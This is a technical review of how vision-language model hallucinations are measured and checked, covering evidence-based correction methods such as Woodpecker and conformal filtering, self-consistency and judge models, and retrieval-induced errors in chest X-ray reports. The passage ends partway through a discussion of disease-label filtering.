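# Checking vision-language models against evidence and against themselves

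## Unsupported answers and the two ways of checking them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about them, read documents and draft reports on medical scans. Much of the output is correct, but some of it names objects that are not in the picture or states facts that nothing in the input supports, and these errors read as fluently as the rest. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content in an answer that the image or the supplied evidence does not support.

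Developers can address unsupported answers by training the model differently, or they can leave the model as it is and check its answers while it runs. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts most existing checks into two families. The first uses outside sources, such as an object detector or a knowledge base, and errors in those sources carry over into the check. The second measures the model's own uncertainty, usually by running it many times, which takes more computing time. Developers can also add information from outside sources to the model's input, so that the model bases its answer on that information from the start.

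### From image to text

The model first turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. In the LLaVA family of open models these vectors enter the language model as if they were extra words in the prompt; other designs compress them first, or mix image and text throughout. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one (the likeliest, or a weighted random draw), and the process starts again with that token added. Tong and colleagues write the whole thing as a product:

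p(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens, image, question)

Every factor depends on both the image and the words so far, and the formula doesn't fix the relative influence of the two.

The trouble starts with the language part of the model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text what words tend to follow others. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) describes the resulting language prior as statistical patterns memorised in pretraining. In practice, the prior is the answer the model expects from the words alone, without the image.

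In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model has to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers collected items on which a model's text-only guess was wrong and the model kept that guess after getting the image, then asked four models yes/no questions about the images. The models answered correctly 64% to 93% of the time when asked whether the right thing (soccer, say) was in the picture, but only 16% to 30% of the time when they had to rule out the tempting alternative, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. So the models had usually picked up the visual information, but it didn't override what the text suggested.

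Even when a model answered all of these questions correctly, its final answer was wrong slightly more often if the prior was very strong, by 2 to 8 percentage points across five models. Some of the groups compared had only a few dozen items. Fang and colleagues also report that the larger models often overrode the misleading text, so simple conflicts like this one no longer reveal much about stronger systems. Harder visual tasks still do. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) reports a test of estimating the real size of objects from a photograph. On one of its two image collections, no open vision-language model given the image beat ChatGPT 5.5 given only the text.

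### Three failures and a kettle

Suppose someone photographs a red kettle in a shop and asks a model about it, and the system pastes the manufacturer's product page into the prompt. The page gives the capacity as 1.5 litres and does not mention a guarantee.

An answer that describes the kettle as blue contradicts the image. An answer that includes a five-year guarantee is not supported by the supplied text, though there may well be a guarantee. If the page misprints the capacity as 1.5 litres and the kettle holds 1.7, an answer of 1.5 litres is faithful to its source but false.

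An answer is faithful if it agrees with the input it is supposed to rest on, whether or not it is true of the world. A check that compares answers with the product page will therefore catch the invented guarantee but miss the wrong capacity, because the page contains the same error. A worse version of the capacity error occurs when the page is accurate but describes a different kettle, so the answer repeats something true of that kettle and false of the one in the photograph. This is called retrieval-induced hallucination, meaning that a claim appears in both the retrieved evidence and the answer but is not true of the image in question.

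### Putting evidence in the input

Without outside help, the system samples its answer from

p(answer | image, question)

With evidence-conditioned generation it samples from

p(answer | image, question, evidence)

The evidence can be a detector's list of objects, an encyclopedia passage, or similar images with their captions. The idea of supplying evidence to a model comes from text-only systems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) added passages retrieved from Wikipedia to the input of a text generator.

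Conditioning on retrieved evidence shifts the probabilities of possible answers but does not rule any out. On one set of questions, the 2020 system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained it, because the generator could still draw on what it had learned in training. This helps on a quiz, but it is a problem for someone who wants every sentence to rest on the evidence, because errors learned in training can reach the output the same way.

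### Asking more than once

The other family of checks needs no outside source. If a model is shown a red kettle and asked its colour ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, it should answer "red" every time. If it is asked for the serial number on a blurred label, its answers will probably vary, because the image leaves many possibilities about equally likely. Guesses vary more than answers the model knows, so disagreement is a warning that the model may be guessing.

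Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a voting rule for text problems. They sampled many worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

A consistency check on a vision-language model can rephrase the question or alter the image, by cropping it, rotating it or adding noise, and then compare the answers. When the answers are free text, semantic entropy measures how much their meanings vary. Contrastive decoding also uses an altered image, but as it chooses each word, it subtracts the word scores for that image from those for the original.

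Checking a model against its own repeated answers assumes that errors are not shared across runs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to produce random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the statistical version. If each independent sample has a better than one-half chance of being right, a vote over enough samples is almost certainly right, and even a 30% chance can be enough if the wrong answers differ from one another.

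But that probability applies to a single question, while the accuracy people quote is usually an average over many. A model with 60% accuracy may have a 60% chance of being right on every question, in which case voting corrects nearly all its errors. Or it may always be right on 60% of the questions and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others, in which case voting corrects nothing and every error is unanimous. Agreement shows how concentrated the model's probabilities are, but not whether they are concentrated on the right answer.

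If a model picks at random among ten colours, five runs all agree about once in 10,000 tries. If the language prior gives the wrong answer, "volleyball", a 95% probability, five runs all agree on it 77% of the time.

Visual errors do often look like the volleyball case. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time to count features in altered pictures, such as the legs on a three-legged bird or the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The models scored 100% on the unaltered versions and averaged 17% on the altered ones. About 76% of all answers matched the one wrong answer the researchers had predicted, which was the usual number of legs or stripes. Those models are old now and their scores shouldn't be read as current, but a consistency check that takes a vote cannot fix errors when most of the answers share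 the same mistake.

A newer result in *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) supports this. Wang and Lai took objects that models had wrongly mentioned in captions and asked the same models, in a separate question, whether each object was in the image. The models took back 44% to 62% of their hallucinations and reaffirmed the rest. Asking the same model a second question is therefore worthwhile, but it misses roughly half of the hallucinations.

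### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It isn't enough when a system can abstain (decline to answer), because a system that answers only the easiest question in a thousand will have very high accuracy. Accuracy therefore needs to be interpreted together with coverage, the share of questions the system still answers after a check has rejected some.

Take 1,000 answers of which 20% are unsupported, and a check that rejects 70% of the unsupported answers and 10% of the supported ones.

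| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Still answered | 720 | 60 | 780 |

The check leaves 780 of 1,000 answers, a coverage of 78%, and 60 of those 780 (7.7%) are unsupported. It has cut the error rate by more than half but has also removed 80 good answers. If it caught only half of the unsupported answers, as self-questioning roughly does, 12.2% of the remaining answers would be unsupported.

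As models get better, the check rejects more good answers for each bad one it catches. If only 5% of 1,000 answers are unsupported at the start, the original check rejects 95 good answers and 35 bad ones. The error rate among the remaining answers falls to 1.7%, but nearly three in four rejections are false alarms.

Most checks produce a score, which needs a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a check performs without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can still be misleading. In Wang and Lai's tests, self-questioning had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 but still missed all those reaffirmed hallucinations, whose scores overlapped with those of real objects.

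Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that models hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, possibly because they infer new objects from the ones they have already named. The researchers therefore tested a baseline that ignored the image and the words and used only an object's position in the caption. It averaged an AUROC of 0.80 over six models, while the best of seven detection methods averaged 0.81. Any AUROC for long captions should be compared with this position-only baseline.

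Two tests of object hallucination turn up in almost every paper. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, has the model caption photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object, and matches the nouns in each caption against the objects known to be in the image. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) spells out the reference list: everything in the COCO object labels plus everything in the human-written captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the sentence-level score:

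CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRᵢ, the companion metric to CHAIRₛ, is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. CHAIRₛ puts long captions at a disadvantage because it counts a caption with one hallucinated object the same as a caption with five. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) reports that hallucination rates rose with caption length and with the number of objects in the scene for every method it compared.

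POPE consists of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a fork in the image?" According to *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), each image gets three questions about objects that are in it and three about objects that are not, for 9,000 image-question pairs in total. The absent objects come in random, popular and adversarial sets. Adversarial objects are ones that usually appear alongside something in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. A model that always answers yes scores 50%.

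POPE is close to the end of its usefulness. It takes its labels from COCO, and some of them are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels, and the ranking of models shifted noticeably. *DASH* (2025) describes the benchmark as saturated, because so many of the few remaining false "yes" answers were due to label noise. In the tests of *SpecLook* (2026), a method for speeding up models that inspect an image in several steps, POPE counted 234 of the answers given after a single look as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real mistakes. A gain of a point or two on the original POPE may therefore not reflect a real improvement.

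### How common it still is

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how hallucinations are counted. Wang and Lai had Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, write long captions (about 318 words on average) for 500 COCO photographs. The official CHAIR script flagged a hallucinated object in 57.8% of the captions. Some of these were miscounts, such as the colour orange counted as the fruit or "seated" counted as a chair, and without them the figure was 46.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked the images twice to judge whether each remaining object was absent. Only 54 of the 500 images, about 11%, had an object that both passes judged absent. In much of the rest, COCO's annotators had missed an object that was in the photograph, or the script had mistaken a word's meaning, as when it counted a "vessel sink" as a boat.

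The eleven percent figure is also too low because CHAIR checks only 80 kinds of object. When the same researchers had every noun judged on 500 images from another benchmark, about one in twenty was a hallucination, and roughly half of the hallucinated nouns were outside that benchmark's official vocabulary. In another set of 100 scene images, 51 captions contained at least one hallucinated noun. The same model made both passes of judgments, so these counts also rely on a consistency check and share the usual weakness of such checks.

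*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14% hallucination rate for the same Qwen model on questions about whether objects exist. Some of the images had been edited to make the questions harder, so the figure doesn't strictly apply to ordinary photographs.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*. They tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images, half from COCO and half film stills of complicated social scenes. The four older models hallucinated, especially on the film stills, but the five recent ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never did.

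The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked for one sentence and told the recent models to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. They also counted misidentified objects as a separate category of error. Wang and Lai tested only small open models, which wrote hundreds of words. A current model asked what is going on in a photograph will rarely invent anything, but a small model asked to list everything on a kitchen counter may well mention a cup that isn't there several paragraphs into its answer.

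## Correcting a description with object detectors: Woodpecker and its successors

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses off-the-shelf models to correct mistakes, such as an extra cup, in a finished image description. Separate vision models check the described objects against the image, and a language model rewrites whatever fails the check.

### Five stages on one caption

Suppose a photograph shows a red kettle and three mugs, and a model writes "A blue kettle stands next to two mugs and a toaster." The colour and the number of mugs are wrong, and there is no toaster. If every part works, Woodpecker handles the caption like this:

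| Stage | What does the work | Output for this caption |
|---|---|---|
| Key concept extraction | GPT-3.5-turbo | kettle, mug, toaster |
| Question formulation | A fixed template for existence and number, GPT-3.5-turbo for the rest | "Is there any toaster in the image? How many are there?" and "What colour is the kettle?" |
| Visual knowledge validation | Grounding DINO for existence and number, BLIP-2 for the rest | One kettle, three mugs, no toaster; "red" |
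| Visual claim generation | Templates, and a model that turns a question and its answer into a statement | "There are 3 mugs." "There is no toaster." "The kettle is red." |
| Hallucination correction | GPT-3.5-turbo | "A red kettle stands next to three mugs", with coordinates for each object |

Grounding DINO is an open-set object detector, meaning it takes an image and a word and draws a box around everything that matches the word. BLIP-2 is an older model that answers questions about images. Yin and colleagues chose it because it gives shorter answers than chat-style models and hallucinates less.

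GPT-3.5-turbo corrects the caption using the list of claims, with an instruction to change as little as possible. It has no access to the photograph, so the only evidence in the system is the output of the two vision models. If Grounding DINO mistakes a bread bin for a toaster, a toaster wrongly mentioned in the caption stays there. The questions are based on the caption, so they don't cover objects that it leaves out. Chain-of-verification, a method from text-only work, follows the same order of draft, questions and revision. Woodpecker's evidence does come from the photograph being described, whereas a chest X-ray system that retrieves other patients' reports relies on evidence from other images.

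### What it gained and what it deleted

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four models of the time, using a small sample of POPE, the yes/no test of object presence. Each of the three settings had 50 images and 300 questions. These are the results with randomly chosen absent objects, where recall is the share of present objects that the system confirmed:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
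|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 85.3% | 34.7% | 77.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% | 86.3% | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Otter | 72.3% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 78.7% |

The "after" columns are more informative than MiniGPT-4's 31-point gain. All four models end up with nearly the same scores because the correction replaces the model's answer with the detector's. Yin and colleagues also ran Woodpecker on a dummy model that always answers "yes", and on another benchmark, MME, 79.2% of the corrected answers were right. So on simple questions like these, Woodpecker is more or less Grounding DINO and BLIP-2 with a language model attached, and the original model has little effect on the result.

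That also means Woodpecker introduces the detector's mistakes. Before correction, LLaVA said "yes" to 126 of the 150 objects that were present and to 18 that were absent; after correction, it said "yes" to 118 and 5. On balance, the correction removed 13 invented objects and 8 real ones, for a net gain of five questions out of 300. LLaVA gained more in the adversarial setting, where accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.7%. But a model that already recognizes objects better than the detector could well become less accurate after correction.

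On MME, which gives up to 200 points per category, correction raised LLaVA's score from 95 to 160 on counting and from 78 to 155 on colour, but only from 53 to 55 on position. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 was weak on positions and that GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't infer them from box coordinates. They also had GPT-4V grade free descriptions from only ten prompts, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from 7.1 to 7.8 out of 10.

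### CEBC and the choice of a threshold

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and Woodpecker used Grounding DINO's default cut-offs. A stricter cut-off would delete more invented objects, but also more real ones. *CEBC* (Conformal Evidence-Bounded Control; Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off from data instead.

CEBC first produces a base answer, either by taking the most likely token at each step or by sampling several answers and keeping the best. It then checks the objects mentioned against the output of an off-the-shelf detector and revises or removes unsupported mentions, changing as little else as possible. A selection rule prioritises agreement with the evidence, then penalises unnecessary length and changes of wording.

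The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a way of turning any score into a decision with a known error rate. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of invented objects to survive the edit. She runs the captioning model on photographs whose contents she knows, collects 99 mentions of objects that aren't there, and writes down the detector's confidence for each. Most of these scores will be low, but some will be high because something in the picture resembled the object. She sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 90th from the bottom. With n scores and a tolerated rate α, the rule is

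threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

Now suppose the model hallucinates another object in a new photograph. If this case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It must land in the top ten to beat the threshold, so it has a 10% chance of doing so.

This argument holds even if the detector is poor, but the threshold would then rise until it removed 90% of the invented objects along with most of the real ones. The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint probability. Calibrating on kitchens and then deploying the system in warehouses breaks this assumption, as does switching to a different captioning model after calibration.

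Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average, so the system could let through 2% of invented giraffes and 30% of invented forks and still meet the target. It also limits only the share of invented mentions that survive, so the error rate among the surviving mentions depends on how many were invented to begin with. If 200 of 1,000 mentions are invented, and the threshold keeps 10% of those and 85% of the real ones, then 20 inventions survive alongside 680 real objects, an error rate of 2.9%. If 600 are invented, 60 survive alongside 340 real objects, and the error rate is 15% under the same guarantee.

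Mishra and colleagues report lower hallucination rates for several models, on the CHAIR measures for captions and on POPE. The standard quality scores stayed level or improved, including CIDEr and BLEU, which compare the wording with human-written captions, and CLIPScore, which measures how well text and image match. These scores matter because CHAIR doesn't penalise the deletion of a real object. They are a rough safeguard, though, since human captions are usually short and deleting a background mug may not lower the scores. CEBC also controls only object mentions, so it doesn't correct the colour when a red kettle is described as blue.

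### What a guarantee costs

Users mostly care about the error rate among the claims that remain. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a filter, ConfLVLM, that bounds this rate directly. It splits text into single claims, scores each one, and drops those below a calibrated threshold. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, measured how much such a filter discards.

They used no detector. They scored each claim by how much its probability dropped, on a log scale, when a black image replaced the photograph, on the theory that an invented object is about equally likely with either image. In a test on 1,440 claims about objects, half of them false, holding the error rate of the open model LLaVA-1.5 to 5% required discarding 82% of the claims. Allowing a 20% error rate still required discarding 60%.

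Those figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold and measured the error on the same data. A guarantee has to allow for luck in the calibration sample. Xu and colleagues count k errors among n accepted claims and use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula, to compute the highest true error rate that is still plausible. To certify a 5% error rate with 90% confidence, a single fixed threshold needs at least 45 accepted claims without an error. Trying 17 thresholds and keeping the best raises this to 101, since each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck. On a separate set of 3,000 claims, the certified filter kept 14% of claims at the 5% level and 23% at the 10% level.

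Xu and colleagues' remedy is to zoom in on doubtful claims before discarding them. Their system scores several crops of the image and takes the highest score. Keeping the old threshold breaks the guarantee, because extra crops can raise a false claim's score but never lower it. With a 10% target, the old threshold kept 60% of claims but exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. When the researchers calibrated on the scores after zooming, the guarantee held and the filter kept 32% of claims, compared with 23% without zooming. With a 5% target, zooming didn't help, because the system had more settings to choose from and so needed more evidence to certify any of them.

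They also tested the system on captions that LLaVA-1.5 had written itself, taking one object mention from each of 1,563 captions. About 21% of the mentions were hallucinations. The system certified 34% of all the mentions at the 10% level and essentially none at the 5% level.

The newer Qwen3-VL did no better than LLaVA-1.5 with this kind of score. On POPE with a 10% target and no zooming, an uncertified version of the filter kept 28% of LLaVA-1.5's claims when the absent objects were random and 3% when they were adversarial. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 5% and 2%. The problem is the score rather than the calibration, because a score based on the model's own probabilities doesn't separate real objects from plausible inventions very well. A detector that works well on the images at hand ought to do better.

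### A model's own caption as evidence

Replacing the detector with the model's own description of the image can lower accuracy. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) tested this on HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading questions, by having models describe each image first and then read the description while answering. Accuracy fell from 61.19% to 51.31% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and from 66.71% to 59.88% for InternVL3-8B.

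The caption can't contain anything new about the photograph. Li and Zhang generated it by always taking the likeliest token, so the image and the model fully determine it. For a perfect reasoner,

p(truth | image, caption) = p(truth | image)

The same is true of a detector's boxes, which also come from the photograph. A detector still helps because it was trained on different data and so makes different mistakes. Suppose a captioning model wrongly reports a toaster in 10% of kitchen photographs, and so does an unrelated detector. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of the photographs. When a model checks its own caption against the photograph, the caption and the check can both be wrong in as many as 10%.

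That explains why the caption gives no independent confirmation, but not why it does harm. To find out, Li and Zhang wrote two questions for each of 425 photographs, one about the whole scene and one about an object that took up less than 5% of the picture. Adding the caption raised average accuracy across four models from 65.4% to 70.1% on the scene questions, but lowered it from 70.8% to 63.2% on the detail questions. So the caption can help, presumably by mentioning things the model would otherwise have overlooked.

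Most of the harm came from what the captions left out. The model could often see a detail but answered from a caption that didn't mention it. Accuracy on the detail questions rose by 5 to 7 points when the caption mentioned the small object and fell by 10 to 14.5 points when it didn't. In the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding a caption reduced the share of attention on the image from 58% to 43.5%. Filler text of the same length did little damage in the reasoning version of the model, and shifting attention back to the image recovered much of the lost accuracy.

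Putting a detector's object list in the prompt might distract the model in the same way if the list omits a small object. Li and Zhang's fix is to run the model with and without the caption. The method gives the caption weight only if the model is unsure without it and more confident with it, and it requires more to overturn a confident answer. Accuracy on HallusionBench rose to 64.77%, with about 2.3 times the usual computation.

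### A separate judge for each step

A second vision-language model can also act as the checker. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It separates perception steps, which report what is in the image ("there are three mugs"), from reasoning steps, which draw conclusions ("so one person has no mug"), and checks only the perception steps against the image.

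The judge finds the first unfaithful perception step. The original model then gets up to three tries to rewrite that step, with an instruction to ground it in the image. Woodpecker edits a finished text, but here the model also redoes everything after the corrected step, so a wrong count doesn't carry over into the conclusion.

Uppaal and colleagues tested several judges with ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model, on the 300 questions of a visual benchmark called MMVP:

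| Judge | Unfaithful perception steps | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The separate judges removed at least three quarters of the unfaithful steps, while the model judging itself removed less than a quarter. This is consistent with the argument about shared errors, but the separate judges were also much stronger models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The effect on final answers is unclear. The drop from 35% to 32% is nine questions, which could easily be chance. Another small model, OpenVLThinker, also lost three points of accuracy while its unfaithful steps fell from 11.8% to 2.3%. But on HallusionBench, ThinkLite-VL's score rose from 55.3% to 64.3% with the Claude judge.

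Claude 4 Sonnet did the scoring, so it may have overlooked the same errors that another Claude model had missed. The similar result with the Qwen judge makes this less likely, although models from different developers can still make the same errors. The models that Vo and colleagues tested mostly gave the same wrong counts for altered animals and logos. In a separate check on 300 examples, Claude 4 Sonnet's counts of unfaithful steps had a correlation of 0.69 with those of two of the researchers, which is decent but much too low to treat the model and the researchers as interchangeable.

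This kind of judge can assess anything it can read in an image, including charts and printed text, where detectors perform poorly. Uppaal and colleagues tried giving the judge bounding boxes from Grounding DINO as extra evidence but dropped them because they were too noisy to help. In one of their examples, the detector had to locate "direct labor" and "factory utilities expense" in an accounting table.

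Woodpecker's detector gives a count of three mugs, but this judge only has the small model try again, without providing the right answer. Of the 5,532 steps that the judge flagged, the model fixed 2,096 on the first try and another 1,219 on the second or third. The remaining 2,217, or 40%, still failed, probably because the model couldn't make out what was in the image, and the last failed attempt at each stays in the text. A developer who is already paying for a stronger model to read every step might do better to have it rewrite the failed steps, or answer the question itself from the start.

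## Retrieved reports in chest X-ray reporting

In chest X-ray reporting, the outside evidence is usually other patients' reports. A retrieval system finds past X-rays that resemble the new one and gives the model the reports radiologists wrote about them. The hope is that similar images have similar findings, so the model can use those reports to describe the new X-ray.

An image encoder, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, first turns the new X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system compares this with the stored embeddings of past studies (a study is one examination, with its images and report), usually by cosine similarity:

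similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The system pastes the reports of the k most similar studies into the prompt, where k is often 3 or 5. The model then writes its own report from the image and the text.

Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from about 65,000 patients at one Boston hospital. Its reports contain a lot of information that a single image can't show, such as comparisons with earlier scans. When a model copies a sentence from one of these reports, the sentence may be true of the original patient but false of the new one, which makes it a retrieval-induced hallucination.

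### Over-reliance on the retrieved text

*RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of the problem by testing LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical version of LLaVA, on yes/no questions that GPT-4 had written from patients' reports. Adding retrieved reports lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 67.4% on 3,470 questions about MIMIC-CXR images, but raised it by two to three percentage points on IU X-ray, a smaller chest X-ray collection, and on a set of eye images.

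They also checked how many of the model's wrong answers with retrieval had been right without it. The share was 59% on MIMIC-CXR and 47% on the other two collections. If those ratios come from the same runs as the accuracy figures, retrieval turned about 19% of all MIMIC-CXR answers from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. On IU X-ray, it made about 11% wrong and corrected about 13%, so the small net gain hid nearly as many new errors as corrections. Some of the new errors may not be due to over-reliance, since almost any change to a prompt changes a few answers.

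Xia and colleagues' first remedy is to calibrate k. For each candidate k, they count the model's errors on n validation questions and test whether the true error rate could still be above a chosen limit α. The test takes the smaller of two p-values, one of which is

p = e · P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of errors)

where e is about 2.72. Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation questions, ten candidate values of k and an error limit of 25%, and accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad k. Each k must then reach a p-value of 0.10/10 = 0.01. A k with 210 errors passes, with p at about 0.005, but a k with 220 errors fails, with p at about 0.04. The guarantee is of the same kind as the certified filters for object claims, and it also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the validation set.

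Calibration sets one k for a whole collection, so it can't reject a misleading report for a particular patient. It raised accuracy on the eye images from 66.2% to 80.6%. On MIMIC-CXR it reached 76.5%, less than a percentage point better than using no reports.

The other remedy, preference tuning, requires training the model. The researchers collected questions that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly with reports, then trained it to prefer the correct answers. Training on about 1,100 such questions from MIMIC-CXR raised accuracy with retrieval from 67.4% to 80.1%, and combining the two remedies raised it to 83.9%. A follow-up system, *MMed-RAG* (2024), also used preference tuning to reduce the share of errors due to over-reliance from 43% to 8%. A hospital that can use a model only through a company's interface may be unable to tune it this way.

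The gain on MIMIC-CXR also depends on the baseline. In Xia and colleagues' results, the same model without retrieved reports scores 82.5% when it picks the most likely token at each step. The full system's gain over that baseline is 1.4 points rather than 8. On the other two collections, it still gains about 9 and 11 points.

### Relevant reports, mismatched reports and none

Yes/no questions show that retrieved text can overturn a right answer, but not what happens when a model writes a whole report. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies with the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5, which they left unchanged. An encoder called BioMedCLIP searched a pool of 400 other studies, none from the same patients, and the model wrote three reports for each X-ray:

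- with the image alone
- with the reports of the three most similar studies
- with three mismatched reports, chosen so that they shared no disease finding with the patient's real report

To score the results, the researchers used CheXbert, a program that reads a report and marks which of 14 categories, mostly diseases, it states as present. Clinical F1 compares these labels with those of the radiologist's own report. It combines precision (the share of reported findings that are right) and recall (the share of real findings that the report includes):

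F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reports in the prompt | Clinical F1 | Outputs with an unsupported finding | Outputs with an unsupported finding that is also in the retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| Most similar | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Relevant reports doubled the clinical score but also raised the share of outputs with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. Both can happen because the model mentioned more findings, some right and some wrong. In 55 of the 100 studies, retrieval recovered a real finding that the image-only report had missed.

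The doubled score is roughly what copying alone would produce. On average, 27% of the findings in the retrieved reports were true of the new patient, and the reports covered 60% of an abnormal patient's findings. A program that ignored the X-ray and listed every finding in the three reports would have an F1 of about 0.38, close to the model's 0.40. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of studies, but it gives little reason to think the model checked the reports against the image.

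The last column of the table needs a control, because three full reports mention many conditions and a finding the model invents may match one of them by chance. The 0% for image-only reports can't serve as that control, since it is zero by definition when the model receives no retrieved reports. Idoko and colleagues therefore compared the image-only reports with the retrieved reports that the model would otherwise have received. In 18% of studies, an unsupported finding matched those retrieved reports by chance.

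They conclude that the observed rates of 76% and 98% are four to five times the chance rate. That ratio is somewhat too high, because image-only reports contain fewer invented findings and so have fewer chances to match. Of the 32 image-only reports with an unsupported finding, 18 (56%) matched the unseen reports. If the 80 retrieval-condition reports with an unsupported finding had matched equally often, the chance rate would be about 45%, still far below the observed 76%.

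The wording of the outputs is stronger evidence. With relevant reports in the prompt, 95% of outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared verbatim in the retrieved text but not in the patient's real report. The figure was 100% with mismatched reports and zero without retrieval, so stock phrases can't explain the overlap. The longest copied run in an output had a median length of 17 words, and one reached 70.

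Much of the copied text was specific to the earlier patient. One output included "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" and another "right breast is absent". *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system whose drafts must cite the reports they draw on. Citations would let a radiologist trace the goitre to the earlier report, but they wouldn't stop the model from copying it.

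### Why a similarity threshold doesn't help

Discarding retrieved reports whose X-rays aren't similar enough would not have helped in Idoko and colleagues' data. The best match had an average similarity of 0.944 in the studies where retrieval induced a hallucination and 0.941 in those where it didn't. When the researchers sorted the 100 studies into four equal groups by similarity, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination from the least to the most similar group were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. A threshold that kept only the most similar quarter would therefore have kept the group with the highest rate. The lower rate in the third group comes from a difference of about five studies out of 25 and could easily be chance.

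One reason is that the scores hardly vary. The best matches all scored between 0.860 and 0.979, so nearly every X-ray had a neighbour that looked close. Idoko and colleagues think the similarity mostly reflects anatomy and how the image was taken. Two people of similar build, X-rayed from the same angle, produce similar images even if one of them has a small nodule, because the nodule changes only a few pixels.

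This matters most for healthy patients. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease label, the system retrieved at least one abnormal report. In one of these normal cases, the model correctly reported no findings from the image alone, but it reported a lung lesion when given the relevant reports and six unsupported findings when given the mismatched ones.

The 24 out of 28 is partly due to how common abnormal studies are, though. They made up 72% of the evaluation set. If the pool had the same mix, three reports picked at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the retriever. When the system kept only the closest report, 13 of the 28 normal X-rays (46%) got a normal one, compared with 28% for a random pick. So similarity probably carries some information about disease, but not much, and retrieving three reports makes a mismatch more likely. A pool with more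 normal studies would presumably do less harm to healthy patients.

Idoko and colleagues then tried filtering by disease. They compared the labels of each retrieved report with those of the patient's real report, using the Jaccard index:

J = findings in both reports / findings in either report

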